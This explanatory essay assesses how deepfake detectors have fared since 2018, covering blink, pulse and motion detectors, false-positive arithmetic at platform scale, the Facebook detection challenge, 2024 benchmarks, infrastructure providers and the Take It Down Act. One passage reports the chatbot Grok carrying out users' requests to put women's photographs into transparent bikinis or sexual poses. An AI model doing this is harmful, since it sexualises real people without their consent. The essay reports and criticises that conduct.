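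A better objection is that a platform can combine several checks. Hany Farid, then a forensics researcher at Dartmouth College and a member of DARPA's Media Forensics team, favoured looking for physical inconsistencies such as incorrect lighting, according to Hot Air. A forger who had learned to add blinks would still have to get the light right. If a site used three independent detectors that each missed 20% of fakes, only 0.8% of fakes would get past all three. But if each detector also flagged 5% of genuine videos, together they would flag about 14% of them. The checks also may not be independent, because a face swap copies much of its lighting, as well as the pulse, from the source footage. One improvement in copying could therefore weaken both the lighting and pulse tests.

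The histories of the blink and pulse detectors support Cole's prediction better than her explanation of it. Makers who trained on video to get a better likeness would have added blinks even if they hadn't heard of Lyu's work. The pulse in Eisert's deepfakes was an unintended result of accurate copying. A cue can therefore disappear even if nobody is trying to evade detection, so neither a researcher's secrecy nor a toolmaker's promise will preserve it. The traces that XceptionNet detected survived a visual improvement in the fakes, at least once the network had examples of the improved fakes. The outlook for learned detectors is therefore somewhat better than Cole suggested, provided that someone keeps collecting new fakes and retraining the detectors.

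### Whether detection misses the harm

Cole's second argument is strongest against detection that only exposes a fake, and she was too quick to treat filters that block uploads the same way. Many pornographic deepfakes had the word "deepfake" in their titles, so a label confirming it would not have helped the women in them. A filter that blocks the upload is more useful because it limits who sees the video, whether or not anyone would have believed it.

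Still, a deepfake filter only estimates whether a video is fake, while the harm depends on consent. It would pass a genuine video that a former partner had posted without permission, and it might flag a face swap that everyone had agreed to. A filter can act before a video is published on its own site, but it has no effect on other sites. Once a video is out, there is "little real recourse", according to the legal scholar Franks, whom Chen quotes in *Three threats posed by deepfakes that technology won't solve*.

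The edited interview is good evidence for the narrower point that a face-swap detector would have missed it. Cole offered no experiment showing that viewers ignore proof that a video is fake. She also quoted Senator Marco Rubio's worry that news outlets would broadcast a fake video of a politician with the politician's denial at the end, and that most viewers would believe the video. A reliable detector would help in that case by letting newsrooms check the video before broadcasting it.

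A year later, Britt Paris and Joan Donovan reached a similar conclusion in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, a report for the research institute Data & Society. *AI can't protect us from deepfakes, argues new report* (Schiffer, 2019) summarises their argument that deepfakes belong to a long history of media manipulation and need both a social and a technical response. Paris and Donovan also warned that relying on AI could concentrate more data and power in private companies, a danger that Cole's essay doesn't discuss. For Gfycat's filter to recognise private people as well as celebrities, for example, Maru would have needed a database of their faces, which the company would have had to collect. A detector like XceptionNet doesn't need such a database because it looks for signs of forgery rather than identifying the people in the video.

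Paris and Donovan wanted platforms to employ more human moderators and improve their working conditions, according to Inverse's *A.I. created the madness of deep fakes, but who can save us*. Paris (2019), in *The deeper danger of deepfakes*, went further, calling for platforms to be legally accountable for spreading defamatory content. Farid later told Scientific American that he doubted filtering could solve the problem. He too called for new liability rules, along with pressure on the businesses that make digital deception cheap and profitable.

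Even under these proposals, platforms would need some way to detect the videos. Liability might even lead companies to spend more on detection. Gfycat had decided that scanning its old uploads was too expensive, at a time when leaving deepfakes online cost it very little.

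## Detection projects after 2018 and how Cole's forecast has held up

In June 2019 Motherboard published an article, with reporting contributed by Cole, about a detector that its makers thought social networks could simply install. Researchers at the University of Southern California had designed it to look for faces that moved unnaturally. Wael Abd-Almageed, who led the project, said it would work on anyone because it analysed how a face moved, regardless of whose face it was. That would have avoided the main weakness Cole had seen in Gfycat's filter, which could recognise only celebrities.

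### Motion between frames

The face-swap software of the time generated each frame separately, without keeping neighbouring frames consistent, so a blurred eye or broken jawline could appear or disappear from one frame to the next. *Recurrent Convolutional Strategies for Face Manipulation Detection in Videos* (Sabir, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector that looks for such changes across five frames.

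The program first finds the corners of the eyes and mouth and the tip of the nose, then shifts, turns and scales each frame to keep these points in the same place, which removes ordinary head movement. One neural network converts each aligned face into a list of features. A second network processes the five lists in forward and reverse order and classifies the face as real or fake.

The researchers trained and tested the detector on heavily compressed videos from FaceForensics++. It correctly classified 96.9% of the deepfake test material, compared with 93.46% for the best earlier detector. The table compares the full detector with a version that saw one aligned frame at a time, to show how much the sequence of frames contributed.

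| Type of forgery | One frame (% correct) | Five frames (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 96.4 | 96.9 |
| FaceSwap, an older face-swapping method | 96.1 | 96.3 |
| Face2Face, which transfers expressions | 87.18 | 94.35 |

The extra frames helped a great deal with Face2Face but added only half a percentage point on deepfakes. Aligning the faces had helped more with deepfakes, raising the single-frame score from 94.5% to 96.4%. In USC's announcement, *Deep Fakes*, Blumenthal (2019) presented movement as the key to the method and suggested that it could check Facebook uploads in near real time. For deepfakes, though, the detector relied mostly on flaws visible in a single frame. The researchers had also trained and tested it on the same kinds of forgery, so a platform could tell little from the scores about how the detector would handle new kinds.

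That week USC presented a second detector, which Hao Li had developed with Farid and others. It learned the facial habits of particular politicians from old footage, such as how one of them pursed his lips before answering a question. The Verge's *Deepfake detection algorithms will never be enough* reported an accuracy of 92% or more. The method could protect only people with plenty of footage. Li said that any detector would work for only a short while and that fakes might eventually become undetectable. He and his colleagues had written that face-swap software incorporated blinking shortly after the blink detector became public. So by 2019 at least one person who built detectors was as pessimistic about them as Cole.

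### Errors at the scale of a platform

Delip Rao, a researcher at the AI Foundation, gave The Verge a different reason to doubt the new detectors, one of which was 97% accurate. The article doesn't name that detector, but the USC program's 96.9% would round to the same figure. Rao imagined Facebook running such a detector on about 350 million images a day, in which case it would misjudge 3% of them, or 10.5 million.

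Nearly all of those errors would be false positives, because nearly all of the images would be genuine. In *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) thought that deepfakes might make up less than one in a million of the videos on a real platform. If exactly one in a million of Rao's images were fake, there would be 350 fakes a day. A detector that was right 97% of the time on both kinds of image would catch about 340 of them and wrongly flag 10.5 million genuine images, so about one flag in 31,000 would be correct. If a human reviewer needed ten seconds for each flagged image, Facebook would need more than 3,600 people working eight-hour shifts each day to review them all.

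For even half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine image in a million, and no detector discussed here comes close to that. A platform could make the task easier by scanning only sexual material, where deepfakes are more common, or only clips that users had reported. But scanning only reported clips would give up the main advantage of an automatic filter, which is that nobody has to find the video first.

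### Facebook's challenge

In September 2019 Facebook announced a $10 million programme to improve detectors, including a public competition, the Deepfake Detection Challenge. Vice's *Facebook Just Announced $10 Million ‘Deepfakes Detection Challenge’* welcomed the company's use of paid, consenting actors in the data, since the first deepfakes had relied on pictures of women collected without their consent. The article also pointed out that all seven researchers and technologists Facebook had consulted for its announcement were men, although the harm fell on women. It ended, "There is still no technological solution to deepfakes", which is nearly the title of Cole's 2018 essay.

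Facebook filmed 3,426 actors and used 960 of them in the finished dataset. Competitors received 119,154 ten-second clips for training, of which 100,000 were fakes. Facebook made the fakes with several face-swapping methods but relied mostly on the same autoencoder design as the original Reddit software. A public leaderboard ranked the entries on 4,000 further clips, and a hidden test of 10,000 clips decided the winners. Half of the clips in each test were fake, so guessing would score 50%.

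Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reported that 2,114 participants submitted more than 35,000 models. The best accuracy on the public test was 82.56%, but no model reached 70% on the hidden test. The winner, Selim Seferbekov, ranked fourth on the public test, and his model scored 65.18% on the hidden one. The runner-up ranked 37th on the public test.

The two tests differed mainly in where the clips came from. The public test used only clips Facebook had made from its own footage, while half of the hidden test came from the internet. Dolhansky and colleagues scored the models on each half separately using log loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Lower scores are better, and a program that always answered 50% would score 0.69. Seferbekov's model scored 0.198 on Facebook's clips but 0.661 on the internet clips,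 which correspond to typical *p* values of about 82% and 52%. Unfamiliar faces and filters can't explain most of the gap between the scores, because Facebook's half also showed people the model had never seen and included new disguises such as a flower-crown filter.

Log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes, but by AUC the models did better than guessing on the internet clips, with a best score of 0.734. Dolhansky and colleagues reasonably concluded that such a model could help someone analyse a suspicious video. When the winning model's threshold was strict enough to catch only 10% of the internet fakes, 98% of the clips it flagged were fake. When the threshold was loose enough to catch 90%, only 54% of the flagged clips were fake. If about half of the internet clips were fake, flagging all of them would have been correct almost as often.

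Used as a filter, even the strict setting would miss nine deepfakes out of ten. On a site where one clip in 100 is a deepfake, only about a third of the clips it flagged would be deepfakes.

### Fakes from 2024

Four years later, there was still a gap between laboratory data and material on the internet. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of material that people flagged as possibly fake in 2024, either on social media or by submitting it to TrueMedia.org, a free checking service that journalists and fact-checkers used. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The researchers labelled each item by tracing it to its source, consulting fact-checkers and looking for signs of manipulation.

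They tested three public video detectors, first as released and then after retraining them on 60% of the new collection. The table gives the AUC in each case.

| Detector | Original tests | 2024 videos | 2024 videos, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Two of the three were no better than guessing until the researchers retrained them. The best commercial video detector was 78% accurate, compared with 75% for the retrained GenConViT. Chandra and colleagues suspected that the companies' detectors did better mostly because of better training data. They estimated that a trained person could judge at least 90% of the items correctly.

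These results fit Cole's forecast that detectors would keep falling behind. But two of the three detectors recovered much of their lost performance after retraining, which supports the more hopeful view of learned detectors. However, by the time someone has collected and labelled new fakes for retraining, people will already have seen them.

The test was hard because people tended to send TrueMedia.org things they couldn't judge for themselves, so it probably included few obvious fakes. The commercial results also date from December 2024, and detectors may have improved since. But newer fakes have caused trouble too. The older pulse detector that Harraq and Aldwairi retested in 2026 did little better than guessing on recent talking-face videos.

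Columbia Journalism Review warned reporters in 2025 that performance also varied by medium. The best commercial image detector in Chandra and colleagues' test caught 71% of the fakes, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake. About six in ten of the images were fake, so it must have wrongly flagged roughly 1% of the genuine ones. That error rate is low enough for a newsroom checking one picture, but on Rao's 350 million images a day it would produce about 3.5 million false alarms.

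Most video detectors examine faces, which is a particular weakness for sexual deepfakes. The public ones were 17.4% less accurate on videos in which something other than a face had changed, and retraining didn't fix this. Many sexual fakes no longer involve a face swap, because "nudify" apps keep the person's real face and generate a naked body below it. A detector that looks for a forged face would be examining the part of the person that is real, although the accuracy finding concerns video and these apps often work on photographs.

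### Cole's position in 2026

Farid and Cole appeared on the radio on 22 January 2026 in Science Friday's *Deepfakes Are Everywhere. What Can We Do?* (2026), where Farid explained how nudify apps work. In the preceding weeks, users of the social network X had been replying to women's photographs with requests that Grok, the site's AI chatbot, put them in transparent bikinis or sexual poses. Cole said that making a deepfake had once taken an advanced gaming computer, some coding skill and a whole night, but now took a phone app and one picture. The private people she had worried about in 2018 had become nearly as easy to target as celebrities.

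Neither guest suggested detecting the images after the fact. Cole asked why Apple, which she said was strict about pornography in its app store, still offered Grok there, and guessed that it was because of the wealth and power of Grok's owner. She wanted to see whether the companies would face any consequences, even a basic one such as suspension from the app store until they fixed the problem. She also wanted children to learn about consent and bodily autonomy early, which she thought could make a difference in 10 to 15 years. She accepted that this was too slow on its own and that guardrails, regulation and good laws were needed in the meantime.

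Guardrails are a technical measure, and Farid thought they were the easy part. He said ChatGPT and Google's Gemini would refuse many of the requests that Grok carried out. A company that runs an image generator already knows its pictures are artificial, so it doesn't need a deepfake detector. It has to recognise requests to undress real people, which is much easier than finding the resulting images among millions of uploads. Cole's 2018 essay was about detectors, but its title, *There Is No Tech Solution to Deepfakes*, is therefore too sweeping if it also covers image generators.

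A company can refuse only the requests that people send to its own service. SWGfL's *Mr. Deepfake Is Down, But the Threat of Synthetic Sexual Media Remains* cites an Oxford Internet Institute study of 35,000 downloadable models for making synthetic sexual content, which people had downloaded nearly 15 million times. Someone who runs one of these models at home can ignore any guardrail. Other people use websites built for the purpose. According to 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media*, 31 such sites together received 21 million visits a month and were easy to find through Google, Bing and social media.

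### Cutting off a website

Detection tools played no part in the May 2025 closure of MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes. It was the largest public community for making and sharing deepfakes, according to *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024). Its closing notice, quoted in 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*, said that "a critical service provider" had permanently ended its service and that the site had lost data and would not return. 404 Media didn't know which provider it was or why it had ended its service. The loss of data may have mattered as much as the loss of service, so the case doesn't prove that a provider can close such a site just by ending its service.

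It does show that these sites depend on other companies, a dependence Cole examined in more detail a year later, in the autumn. Cole (2026), in *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds*, reported on research by Farid, Sophie Nightingale and Sarah Morgan. They found 88 sites actively hosting nonconsensual intimate imagery and used public records to identify the companies that served them. Cloudflare provided the largest share of services, including hosting and delivery. Google supplied security certificates and advertising to most of the sites, Namecheap registered many of the addresses, and Proton ran mail servers.

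A company in this position can judge a whole site at once. If the site exists to publish sexual deepfakes, the company doesn't have to decide whether each video is fake, so it largely avoids the false positives that would overwhelm a filter on Facebook. Cloudflare, Namecheap and Proton didn't respond when Cole asked for comment. Google told her that it couldn't investigate without a list of the sites, and WordPress replied that it was open-source software and didn't host the sites. Farid answered that a related company, WordPress.com, does offer hosting.

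This approach suits dedicated sites much better than X, where the abuse appears among ordinary posts. Its effects may also be incomplete. The US Justice Department seized several deepfake domains in June 2026 (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). But Shultz, in *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (2026), found 47 Google results that still led to one seized site more than a month after its seizure. He also thought that producers had moved out of public view after MrDeepFakes and similar collections closed.

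### Removal on notice

The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, nonconsensual intimate imagery, including AI-generated images. It also requires platforms to remove such images when the person shown asks. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains that a platform has 48 hours from a valid request to remove the image and any duplicates, and faces a civil penalty of $53,088 for each violation.

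The law addresses one of Cole's objections to detectors, that they can't tell whether the person in a picture consented. That person does know, and the law applies whether the image is real or fake. Platforms can find duplicates of the image by hash matching.

In other respects the law works like Gfycat's approach to its older clips, which relied on user reports, but it adds a deadline and a fine. The victim still has to find the image, and other people may have copied it by the time the platform removes it. Farid criticised the law on Science Friday for making victims police the internet. False reports are another risk. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, noted that free-speech advocates feared the short deadline would encourage misuse and censorship. A platform has two days to decide and can be fined only for leaving something up, so it has a reason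 to remove a reported image before checking whether the report is valid.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, began enforcing the removal rule on 19 May 2026. The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignored valid requests or had no process for receiving them. It also sent warning letters to 12 nudify sites, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still urging victims to report platforms that missed the deadline. It is unclear whether the agency has fined anyone yet, and experts in CyberScoop's *Here’s how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act* questioned whether it had the resources to enforce the law.

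Cole reported in September that the first man convicted under the criminal part of the law, in Ohio, had received 15 years in prison. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, so it is hard to tell from his sentence what a person would receive for publishing a deepfake alone.

Evidence from Europe suggests that passing a law isn't enough. Shultz searched for 5,872 members of national parliaments and found that one in 14 women and one in 500 men appeared in deepfake pornography or were associated with it in some way. Exposure was no lower in countries with laws specifically about deepfakes. He blamed weak enforcement, but there could be other explanations, such as countries with a worse problem legislating sooner.

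A second audit, *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), found that manipulated sexual images of eight members of the European Parliament, all of them women, were still online. It also found 22 members on "gateway sites", which put a politician's biography or official portrait beside a link to a nudify app. The portraits are genuine, so a deepfake detector would correctly pass them, and the politician has no intimate image to report until someone follows the link and makes one.
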